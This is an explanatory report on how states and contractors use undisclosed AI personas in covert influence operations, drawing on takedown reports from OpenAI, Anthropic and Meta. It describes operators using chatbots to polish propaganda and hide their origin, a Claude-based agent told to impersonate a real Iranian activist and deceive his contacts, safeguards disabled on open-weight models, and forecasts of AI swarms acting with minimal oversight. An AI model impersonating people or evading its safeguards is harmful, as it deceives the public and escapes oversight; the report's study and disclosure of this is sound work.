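# State use of undisclosed AI personas in influence operations

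## What is an undisclosed AI persona, and when is a state behind it?

An undisclosed AI persona is an invented or impersonated person who speaks to the public with AI's help. The audience is not told that the speaker is artificial or who runs it. Governments and the firms they hire have used such personas as commenters, journalists, experts and activists. For example, *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a column in a small Florida newspaper by "Ervin B. Hoskins", a supposed freelance writer, that warned Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran. Operators in Iran had invented Hoskins and six other authors and used ChatGPT to polish the articles. The details come from *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026 after banning the accounts. This is a takedown report, in which a platform or an AI company describes accounts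 it has removed and what they had been doing.

A persona counts as an AI persona if AI produced even part of its face, biography, posts or replies. In the Hoskins case, the operators mainly wanted better English. They also gave most of their authors American biographies and opened social media accounts for them, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

Personas are usually part of an influence operation, an organised effort to shape public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it. This definition is close to the one in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, treats concealment as typical of an influence operation but not essential, so its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes newsroom staff who used Claude to write captions and scripts for Russian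 state television. The Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, defined geopolitical influence operations as those that a state coordinates or supports in its own interest, which excludes any operation that nobody has linked to a state. Different organisations' counts of influence operations may therefore not be comparable.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the centre. The full policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, adds that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or to look authentic. Meta calls the operation foreign interference if the operators are in a different country from their audience. An earlier version of the policy had a clause on "government interference", for operations attributable to a government actor,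 but the current text does not. This fits the position in Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that the company acts on what accounts do, regardless of who is behind them. So when Meta removes a network under this policy, it has found false identities working together, but it has not necessarily established whether a government ran them.

### What falls outside

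Plenty of AI-made political speech is not covert. A broadcaster that labels its computer-generated newsreader tells viewers that the face is artificial and whose channel they are watching. State media that publish under their own name are also open about the speaker, however slanted the content. The same person can produce both open and covert material. Anthropic found a contractor using Claude to write Spanish-language articles for Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and also to supply content for a Telegram channel falsely presented as independent. Only the Telegram channel is covert, because the Sputnik articles are propaganda with a known publisher.

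Campaign advertising falls outside this definition as long as the sponsor is visible, even if the people in the advertisement are synthetic. Meta draws roughly the same line in its rule for advertisers, also titled *Inauthentic Behavior*, which prohibits using fake accounts or pages to deceive people about an advertiser's identity or the origin of its content.

Commercial bots push products or pad follower counts, and most have no political purpose, but influence operations can use the same tools. A Turkish technology company that Anthropic investigated had built a platform to manage about a thousand fake accounts on X, with a setting for how many artificial views each target should get. One request was for a million views for the account of Malaysia's prime minister. Commercial spammers have long inflated view counts, and the practice becomes part of an influence operation when the aim is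 to make a politician look popular.

### Fake personas before AI

Paid staff posed as invented people online long before language models could write passable posts. The best-known employer was the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company belonging to the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose workers posed as Americans around the 2016 US election. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also mentions a 2020 operation, linked to the same agency, that posed as an independent news outlet. Such work requires staff, people who write the target language well, and profile photographs. AI makes all three easier to supply. Anthropic found Iranian institutions using Claude for planning documents that would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranian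 operators English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to print, which he thinks they would have found much harder a few years ago. Generated faces also avoid a weakness of stolen portraits, whose originals a suspicious reader can find. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) reports that fake accounts in Cuba already had AI-generated profile pictures by early 2023. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators with volume and translation but did not solve their main problem, which is distribution.

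### Four grades of state involvement

Attribution is the finding that a given government, company or person ran an operation, with a stated degree of confidence. The terms used for it are imprecise. JURIST used "state-linked" for networks that Meta had tied to governments or to ruling parties, which are distinct from the state. Anthropic describes three Iranian accounts as "state-aligned", which sounds tentative, though it concluded that each user worked within or on behalf of a named state institution. It is safer to sort cases by the investigators' evidence than by these adjectives. Most cases fall into four grades: run by officials, bought from a contractor, aligned with a state but not shown to be directed by it, and known only by country of origin.

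One example of an operation run by officials involved a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement, who wanted help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the case, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) summarises it. Evidence that officials run an operation tends to come from what the users themselves share with the chatbot. The Chinese user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. The Iranian users whom Anthropic banned produced documents with official branding and repeatedly named their institutions, roles and locations. People boast to chatbots, and a letterhead is easy to fake, so the finding is much stronger where outside sources confirm who the user is, as they did for several of the Iranians.

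Sometimes the link to the state runs through an intermediate organisation, and companies can differ in how firmly they attribute such operations. Anthropic traced a Claude user in the Central African Republic to Politology, an influence organisation descended from the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company. Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly took control of Politology in late 2023, and Anthropic called the operation state-directed. OpenAI saw signs of a connection to the same organisation in a Russian operation in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not attribute that operation to any specific actor. The findings don't contradict each other, since the two companies investigated different users, but a reader told only that both operations were "linked to Politology" could easily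 take the findings to be equally strong.

When a state buys personas from a contractor, investigators must connect the personas to a firm and then the firm to a government client. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case with both links. The accounts posed as US residents and Chinese immigrants, and their users probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Work reports, contracts and invoices are the evidence to look for, and these users had asked ChatGPT to write and edit their work reports. Identifying the firm does not prove that a state is behind the personas. The Turkish company with the thousand X accounts was seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

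An operation may be visibly aligned with a state even when its client is unknown. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and counted 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo that typically took the Congolese government's side. It could not confirm who had paid for them and found no evidence that any government directed the work. The evidence for this grade is the content, specifically whose position the personas defend and who would gain if readers agreed. This evidence is weak because a party, a mining company, a diaspora group or a sincere supporter could want the same articles published.

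In the last grade, the evidence points only to a country of origin. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that "very likely originated in Russia" and promoted a supposed institute of experts based in Israel. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location with VPNs (services that disguise where a connection comes from), and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. Their website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. This evidence points to the operators' country, or at least their language, but doesn't identify their employer. Hoskins also belongs in this grade. The prompts were mostly in Persian, the accounts appeared to come from Iran, and OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm, NPR reports. If somebody found the firm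 and a ministry among its clients, Hoskins would be reclassified as a persona bought from a contractor, even though the columns would be the same.

### Who can see the misuse

Investigators obtained the Persian prompts, branded documents and work reports because the operators had typed or pasted them into a hosted model. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can examine the requests and answers, search them for patterns and ban the account. A social media platform usually first sees an operation once the posts are circulating, whereas an AI company such as Anthropic may see it while the operators are still choosing targets and writing biographies. Once the material is sent to X or a newspaper, the AI company has to rely on public sources like everybody else.

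The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. The developer doesn't receive users' requests, so it has nothing to inspect and no account to close. Only the operator has a log of those requests, unless it rents access to the model from a cloud company, as some users do, in which case that company could inspect them too.

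Even when an operation uses only hosted models, each company sees only the part that uses its own. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian-origin operation that was apparently using other companies' AI tools for its videos. Anthropic saw a user in Bangladesh generate about 1,500 image prompts with Claude, which does not make images, and could only suppose that the prompts went to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports operators moving between models, including DeepSeek. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that both hosts its models and publishes their weights, so a company may or may not be watching an operator who switches to it. The publicly known cases are heavily skewed towards people who used ChatGPT or Claude, because those are the people OpenAI and Anthropic could catch.

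### The Breakout Scale

Takedown reports commonly rate an operation's reach on a scale that Nimmo devised before AI-written text was common. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, a paper that the Brookings Institution published in 2020, asks how many platforms and communities the material reached, and then whether anyone outside social media picked it up. There are six categories:

1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
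2. It spreads across several platforms within one community, or across several communities on one platform. Anthropic put the French agency's 70 websites here.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms. OpenAI placed the supposed institute in Israel at the lower end of this category.
4. It leaves social media and mainstream media amplify it. OpenAI gave this rating to the articles by Hoskins and the other invented authors, and a two to the batches of social media comments that the same operators produced.
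5. Prominent people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it. The Russian operation in Latin America is the first that OpenAI has disrupted at this level.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

An outsider can check a rating on this scale, but it is easy to read too much into one, because the score belongs to the whole operation and a persona may have had little to do with it. The Russian operators in Latin America ran an invented woman, "Mia Clark", but their operation scored a five because of a forged email from a Peruvian education office, which led through press coverage to a reaction from a member of the European Parliament. Operations with the same score can also differ. Hoskins had to get past editors who had no ties to the operators. Anthropic also gave a four to the operation in the Central African Republic,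 whose main outlet was a radio station that the Wagner Group had founded and funded, although other local outlets carried the material too. An operation can also score a six for a call for violence that hardly anyone reads.

Above all, the categories track how far material spreads, which is a poor guide when the operators aren't seeking a large audience. The 2026 abstract *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues roughly that the scale suits operations that seek virality better than it suits others. One case in Anthropic's report illustrates this limitation, though the people behind it were aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement and not with a state. They cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. The deception could have had grave consequences for those few people, but it would barely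 register on a scale based on the number of platforms and communities reached.

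## How is a network of AI personas built and run?

Whoever runs a network of AI personas has to invent the people, get accounts for them, give them things to say, coordinate them, and show a superior or client that the work is getting done. AI now does some of this in almost every operation that platforms uncover. Meta found generative AI in every network covered by its *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026), including networks from Russia, Iran and Israel. Some used it only for profile photos, while others automated the production of text, images and video.

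### Identity and face

The first AI-made profile photos came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network makes images and another compares them with real photographs until the fakes pass as real. ThisPersonDoesNotExist, a website launched in 2019, showed a new face each time a visitor refreshed the page. People running fake accounts used it heavily, but they could not choose the face. *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), lists the flaws that gave these portraits away, such as mismatched glasses, misshapen collars and incoherent backgrounds.

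Diffusion models have since overtaken GANs. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until the picture fits a written description, so an operator can choose the person's appearance, clothes and surroundings. Before the 2023 COP28 climate summit in the United Arab Emirates, a network on X that promoted the summit's president used portraits of women in front of local landmarks. Such portraits usually look real at a glance, but repetition can expose them. In a campaign by STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, more than 100 accounts had lifelike diffusion portraits, but some of the men appeared, with slight variations, under several names. Operators targeting Moldova left the image generator's watermark in the corner of their photos.

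The newest personas also appear in videos. Meta uses the term "full-stack synthetic personas" for accounts with AI-made photos, videos and supporting material such as biographies and research articles. Its example is the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli institute of experts run by Russian operators. They gave its invented analysts and journalists profile photos and made videos in which the same faces spoke to the camera. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some of them credited to the wrong authors. The operators spent around $6,400 on advertisements, but only about 200 accounts followed the network's Facebook pages.

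People still decide who a persona should be, and they don't always choose an AI-generated face for it. An Iranian network aimed at African countries posed as nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates. Its operators used pictures of local people with activist symbols laid over them, and reserved AI for the graphics they posted.

### Accounts

A convincing profile photo and fluent English do little to get a persona past a platform's registration checks, and some operators buy accounts. Meta found about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, probably stockpiled so that they would look established when used. Meta treats this as a fraud case, but influence operators use similar suppliers. A network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, appears to have obtained some profiles from account farms.

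Accounts made in bulk tend to have similar creation dates, so an investigator who finds one can look for others created around the same time. The French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news websites had more than 250 commenting accounts. Anthropic found that most of its fake accounts dated from June and July 2025, when the agency was also setting up the sites.

*More sophistication, less slop*, an analysis by the US contractor Two Six Technologies, found no major increase in inauthentic accounts on X between 2024 and 2026. China and Russia each had between 5,000 and 11,000 active ones throughout. An increase would be expected if AI had made accounts much easier to create, and the firm concluded that the two countries' operators were not widely using AI agents to create new ones. The count includes only accounts that the firm recognised as fake, so it would miss any that agents had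 disguised well.

### Posts and replies

Language models help most with the writing. An operator in Kenya chose the topics, talking points and hashtags, then had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, telling it to make them look spontaneous. Anthropic could not link the operator to the government. The same routine also produced advertising for Kenyan shops.

A for-hire network in Israel automated replies to posts. Its operators connected their software to a commercial AI model, which wrote comments to suit whatever the network's main accounts had just posted. Clusters of fake accounts posted the comments to make the main accounts look popular, so that real users would notice them. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts in this case.

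Two Six Technologies found that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their output over three years, even as AI made text easier to produce. The firm thinks their operators are using AI to write better posts rather than more of them. But most of the material that Anthropic traced drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came where a state broadcaster carried the content.

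### Coordination and reports to superiors

In a traditional troll farm, a supervisor told the staff what to write. Several operations that Anthropic investigated kept their doctrine, approved sources and banned words in files that the AI model read at the start of each session. Staff who worked from the same files could keep their messages consistent without ever having met.

Central control also leaves traces. On 11 September 2025 the French agency's websites, which were supposed to be independent newsrooms in different countries, published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Meta identified the networks in its August report by their behaviour, technical traces and connections, which it considers hard to hide entirely, even with AI.

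The last stage is paperwork. The user associated with Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on operations that involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across dozens of platforms, according to Taiwan News's report on OpenAI's findings. So in one of the largest known operations, AI did at least some office work for a large human workforce. In the Central African Republic, the Russian operator used Claude to write employment contracts, job descriptions and a three-strike dismissal procedure. The operator then scored employees' articles and asked Claude which of them to keep.

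Progress reports can mislead the clients who receive them. The Turkish company's control panel for its fake X accounts recorded millions of likes and views for one senior Malaysian official. Anthropic could not verify the figures, and even if they were accurate, they would mostly measure the activity of the company's own bots.

### Meliorator: the Russian bot farm of 2022–2024

Russia is the earliest well-documented case of a state building its own persona software. In 2022 a deputy editor-in-chief at RT, the state broadcaster, led the development of software that could create and run a bot farm of fake social media accounts, because RT's leadership wanted ways to distribute material beyond television. Early in 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a "private intelligence organization" with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members, who included RT employees, had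 access to the bot farm. On 9 July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X. X had already removed many accounts and suspended those that remained. This history comes from investigators' warrant affidavits, so no court has tested it at trial. If the affidavits are right, the operation belongs in the grade "run by officials".

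The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory issued jointly with Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes Meliorator's control panel, which had one tab for "souls" and another for "thoughts". A soul was a false identity. The operator chose a general type, and the software filled in the location, political views and biography. A thought was an action for one soul or a group of souls to carry out, such as liking, reposting or commenting.

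There were three kinds of bot:

- Bots with full profiles, including AI-generated photos, did most of the posting.
- Nearly empty accounts liked what others had shared.
- Bots built from data gathered on the web looked like real people with followers, and repeated the network's claims.

The FBI thought the bots built from web data looked the most legitimate of all, and their profiles had no AI in them.

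AI played a fairly small part in Meliorator by later standards. It helped invent the profiles, while ordinary automation handled most of the actions. Many of the posts that the Justice Department quoted required no writing skill, because they were videos of Vladimir Putin posted by supposed residents of Minneapolis or other American towns. The bots could answer direct messages but generally avoided it, so they didn't have to respond in real time. They worked only on X, though the code contained references to Facebook and Instagram. The network's weak point was that the software registered accounts with email addresses on two domains, which American investigators could seize because the provider was based in the US.

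### The copied activist

Meliorator's developers avoided live conversation, but it was central to an operation that cloned an Iranian activist's account. Anthropic linked that operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. The MEK is not a state, but a government could use the same tools in the same way.

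An AI agent built on Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn his writing style, and the operators told it in Persian that it was now this man. The agent then discussed politics with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, had no idea AI was involved. The network also analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. On one occasion, it sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

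Copying a real person avoids the hardest problem with an invented persona, which is that nobody knows or trusts it yet. The activist already had friends, a history and a recognisable voice. But a contact who reaches the real activist some other way can uncover the deception.

The agent kept long-term memory files and could continue producing content without a person directing each session. But a committee still approved material, and correctors passed it to managers. At least four of the people involved worked for the political front's official media. Anthropic thought the leadership was probably directing the work but could not verify how closely.

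A state-aligned operator has also used AI for live conversation, though to recruit informants rather than for influence. The operator, who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, was trying to get people in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted the messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic was unsure whether the operator belonged to Chinese state security or was a contractor.

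### Agents that run the accounts

On 18 September 2026 The New York Times, citing mostly unnamed US officials and security researchers, reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents for every stage of an influence campaign. According to the article, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the operators downloaded open-weight Chinese models and in most cases disabled the safeguards. Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated the messages. Investigators found that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns were state-backed and traced two Israeli ones to private companies.

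The Iranian campaign is very probably one that Meta had described a month earlier without mentioning agents. Meta removed 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that originated in Iran, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme accounts, criticised Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians. The Times described a similar campaign in the first half of 2026, with nearly 80,000 followers and invented Americans in major cities who shared popular memes, expressed anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians. Neither Meta nor the Times identifies the two as the same network, but so many matching details are unlikely to be a coincidence.

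Even if they are the same, Meta and the Times describe them differently. Meta reported links only to "actors in Iran", while the Times's sources called the campaign state-backed. Meta said only that some of the content was AI-generated, and wrote elsewhere in its report that it had not yet seen agentic AI "deployed extensively at scale by threat actors". The claims that agents ran these accounts and that the Iranian state was behind them therefore both depend on the Times's anonymous sources, who may have had intelligence that Meta lacked or chose not to publish. The network had 35 accounts on Meta's platforms, which a few people could have run by hand.

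One of the two Israeli companies is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. A US security official told the Times that its agents had created thousands of accounts, replied to posts about Israel's coming election, and published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, called the work defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the Times investigation (2026). Sellek said the firm had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents built on DeepSeek, but only about 1,000 worked and their comments were not very successful.

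Both sides agree that AI agents controlled fake accounts and commented on other people's posts, but they disagree about the purpose and where the accounts came from. If IntelEye bought them, its agents did not automate the whole process, and about nine in ten of the accounts were useless. The accounts both supported and attacked the same politician, which is consistent with a technical test but also with an attempt to inflame the argument. In either case, users who replied to these accounts were deceived about whom they were talking to.

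### How close is this to an "AI swarm"?

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) predicted a more capable kind of network more than a year before the Times investigation. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memory, pursue a shared objective in varied tones, adapt in real time, operate with minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms.

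The researchers argue that several advances reinforce each other. One operator could run thousands of personas that coordinate among themselves. The personas could map a social network, find receptive communities and adopt their slang. Because each would write and behave differently, detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts would miss them. They could also test huge numbers of messages, keep the ones that work, and stay in a community for years. The researchers worry most about false consensus, since people tend to adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think. They say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and governed.

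The three cases match parts of this definition:

| Property of a swarm | Meliorator | MEK-linked network | Agent-run campaigns of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Stored identities, no reported memory | Yes | Many accounts, memory not reported |
| Shared goal, varied content | Partly, by type of bot | Yes | Coordinated messages, variety unclear |
| Adaptation in real time | None reported | Yes, in conversation | Replied to posts, no reported learning from results |
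| Minimal human oversight | No, operators chose identities and actions | Partly, a committee approved material | Yes, according to US officials |
| Several platforms | No, X only | Yes | Yes |

The campaigns of 2026 come closest to the forecast in their independence from human operators, though people who knew about them called them crude. That crudeness is compatible with the forecast, because an agent can open accounts and post all day without getting better at persuading people. No public evidence shows agents in a real campaign improving themselves by measuring which messages work and changing tactics across the network as a result.

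In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reported in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that they had found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from AI-assisted writing and from centrally managed sets of personas, so Meliorator does not count as a swarm under their definition. They write that small open-weight models on ordinary hardware can cut the time and cost of writing short posts in a persona's voice, but that nobody has tested this in a real coordinated campaign. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms while AI supplies volume, translation and variation. The Chinese operation with hundreds of staff and the MEK-linked network with its approval committee already look much like this division of work.

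## What have Russia and Iran been documented doing?

Since its public reporting began in 2017, Meta has disrupted 53 covert influence networks from Russia and 41 from Iran, more than from any other country. China is third, with 14.

In 2026, operators in Russia and Iran made heavy use of invented journalists and research institutes. These seem more credible than an unknown account on X because a columnist appears to have been accepted by an editor, and an institute lists its scholars. The method predates AI, and Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the two operations it exposed in October "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

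The table lists the main cases from takedown reports. The company that discovers an operation usually holds most of the evidence, so the last column lists any supporting evidence from other sources.

| Case | Grade of state involvement | Support from outside the company that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Country of origin, possible links to Politology | Official reactions in Peru and Ecuador confirm the hoaxes, but not who ran them |
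| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Country of origin | Location data from X and Instagram, for one persona |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Country of origin | Meta investigated after a tip from OpenAI |
| Doppelganger and its offshoots (Russia) | Contractors and a state-linked organisation | US Justice Department, for the original campaign |
| Central African radio (Russia) | Directed by the state through Politology | Outside researchers identified the people involved |
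| State-media desks (Russia) | Staff and contractors of state media | Published items match Claude's output |
| Three propaganda institutions (Iran) | Run by officials | Public sources confirm the roles of several people |

### Dark Clark

OpenAI named this operation after Mia Clark, the invented woman mentioned earlier. Under her name, people in Russia hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work. The researchers supposedly worked for the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, many of them containing original research. The staff appear to have produced most of the material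 themselves, without knowing that they worked for Russians. OpenAI called the operation the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years (*OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Mia Clark's main role was therefore to employ people. This gave the center real people, which a chatbot could not supply, whom a suspicious visitor could contact and who would honestly vouch for it. Studies of the Indian diaspora do little for Russia by themselves, so the operators may have been building a respectable reputation to use later.

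The operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators used ChatGPT to help write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Their best-documented hoax began on 21 May, when schools in Peru received emails purportedly from education officials. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* reports that the emails told schools to mark a nonexistent "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity" with a 10-to-15-minute event in honour of three Ukrainian political figures.

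The instructions featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whom Moscow has long used to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the operators, some schools complied and sent photographs. OpenAI confirmed that articles accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism then ran in the Peruvian and Polish press. The fraud came to light only two months after the emails, when the Ukrainian embassy made an official inquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning.

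Schools in Ecuador received a similar forgery, with instructions to hold a ceremony where pupils would swear loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American private military company Blackwater. Some schools did, which caused a scandal in the regional press, and the education minister condemned it.

The operators also used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for their superiors. These reports described campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, as NPR notes. But the operators exaggerated some of their successes and took credit for events in which they had played no part. They also asked ChatGPT to find real incidents that they could pass off as their own work. Such a report is therefore weak evidence on its own that Russia was behind an event. One example is a rumour about limits on cash withdrawals in Bolivia, for which the operators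 claimed responsibility.

The same problem affects the suspected link to Politology, the influence organisation descended from the Wagner Group. The operators claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Others had already tied both to Politology, but since the operators took credit for other people's work, they could have done the same with Politology's. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, as members of the organisation might, but so might rivals or people hoping to work for it.

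OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind Dark Clark. BlackSeaNews states as fact that it was, which goes beyond the evidence. For now, the operation belongs in the "country of origin" grade, and even the finding that its operators were in Russia depends on OpenAI's own account.

### Bogus Bylines

In the Iranian operation, OpenAI found almost 100 articles published under the names of Ervin B. Hoskins and the six other invented journalists, all supposedly from Western countries. The articles ran in roughly a dozen online outlets, mostly small or medium-sized publications on international affairs and the Middle East. They appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, more often after the war between the US and Iran began. The total includes syndicated copies, so the operators may have written considerably fewer articles than that. Even 100 articles is only about six a month,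 which a small team could write without AI.

The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and to help prepare pitches to editors and internal reports. They also used it to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention. The articles had a better chance of reaching people because the outlets already had readers, and one had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook.

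The Straits Times reports that X's transparency information showed Hoskins's account connecting through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram's showed that his account there was based in Iran. This information would have given an editor good reason to doubt his biography.

This location data is useful evidence because it comes from two companies other than OpenAI, but it covers only one of the seven personas, and the public knows of it through screenshots OpenAI supplied. Both accounts now appear to be suspended. OpenAI is the only source for the other six personas and the total number of articles, and it did not name the publications.

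### The International Burke Institute

Unlike the operators of Dark Clark, who paid people to do research, those behind the International Burke Institute copied existing work. Its website, registered in February 2025, described an "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The operators took a study of the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor by an emeritus professor at Bradford University and put a Nottingham professor's name on it. They also copied a paper on migration governance from the Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation, and credited it to an Australian professor of food chemistry. Her author page carried her real photograph and presented her as a migration expert.

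The site claimed that many famous experts were affiliated with the institute, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. At least three were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and none of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026). This evidence doesn't rely on any AI company's account, since the scholars know for themselves whether they joined.

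The operators used this borrowed prestige to lend credibility to a "sovereignty index", which supposedly measured how independent each country was. The index portrayed Russia favourably, and the operators cited it to argue that other countries were losing their sovereignty to the US, NATO and the European Union. Reports on individual countries attacked France and Germany in particular.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. It did not write those reports or the articles on the site. It also drafted replies to real Substack users, typically asking them to follow the institute's channel. One operator generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the US, France, Poland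 and Turkey. The operators evidently did not check all their text with ChatGPT, since one of these channels, "American Observer", promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

OpenAI passed what it knew to Meta, which removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. Besides the AI-made analysts and journalists described earlier, Meta found that the operators had uploaded fabricated papers by fictitious authors to genuine academic hosting sites. Meta's investigation also led to people in Russia. The two findings aren't fully independent because Meta's investigation began with OpenAI's tip, but Meta could examine account and advertising records that OpenAI didn't have. Neither company identified an employer or a client.

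A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. They may have known whom they were helping, or been as unaware as the researchers in Latin America.

### Doppelganger's new campaigns

Doppelganger is the most persistent Russian influence operation that Meta tracks. Meta first reported on it in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. The US Justice Department later tied the operation's early infrastructure to that company, to a second firm called Structura, and to ANO Dialog, a non-profit organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. The operation falls between those bought from a contractor and those run by officials. Its attribution is firmer than for the cases above because a government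 investigation reached much the same conclusion as Meta.

For much of its recent history, Doppelganger made little use of personas. By late 2024 it was running huge numbers of advertisements that each consisted of an image with a few words on top. They had no links, and the operators did not try to build an audience. Meta says its automated systems typically block these advertisements before anyone sees them. The advertisements stopped for more than a month in late January 2026. They resumed in March with a new target, Hungary, shortly before its election, and returned to France and Germany in late May.

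The organisations behind Doppelganger also started smaller campaigns that tried harder to seem local. People at the Social Design Agency promoted invented news brands, such as "Pulse Media UA", to audiences in the EU and Ukraine. Their network had 21 accounts and Pages on Facebook and Instagram, and about 1,300 accounts followed its Pages.

ANO Dialog ran a network targeting Armenia's June 2026 parliamentary election in support of the "Strong Armenia" party and the Russian-Armenian billionaire Samvel Karapetyan. One of its personas was "Ani", supposedly a 25-year-old who divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan and offered Armenians in Germany her honest opinions. Meta thinks AI probably generated her. The network also made AI videos whose characters matched its generated profile photos, which would previously have taken a lot of manual work. It had 51 accounts and Pages, with about 9,600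 accounts following its Facebook Pages and about 10,400 following its Instagram accounts.

A second ANO Dialog campaign, run with a Russian public relations firm, also used a fictitious research institute. Under the institute's name, the operators polled Moldovans with emotionally charged, leading questions, then advertised the answers as if they were trustworthy statistics. GLOBSEC, a think tank in Slovakia, had exposed the institute before Meta's report. In the US, the same campaign placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, on news sites that publish for a fee. It also surveyed Americans on whether they viewed him positively, apparently to see whether the articles were working.

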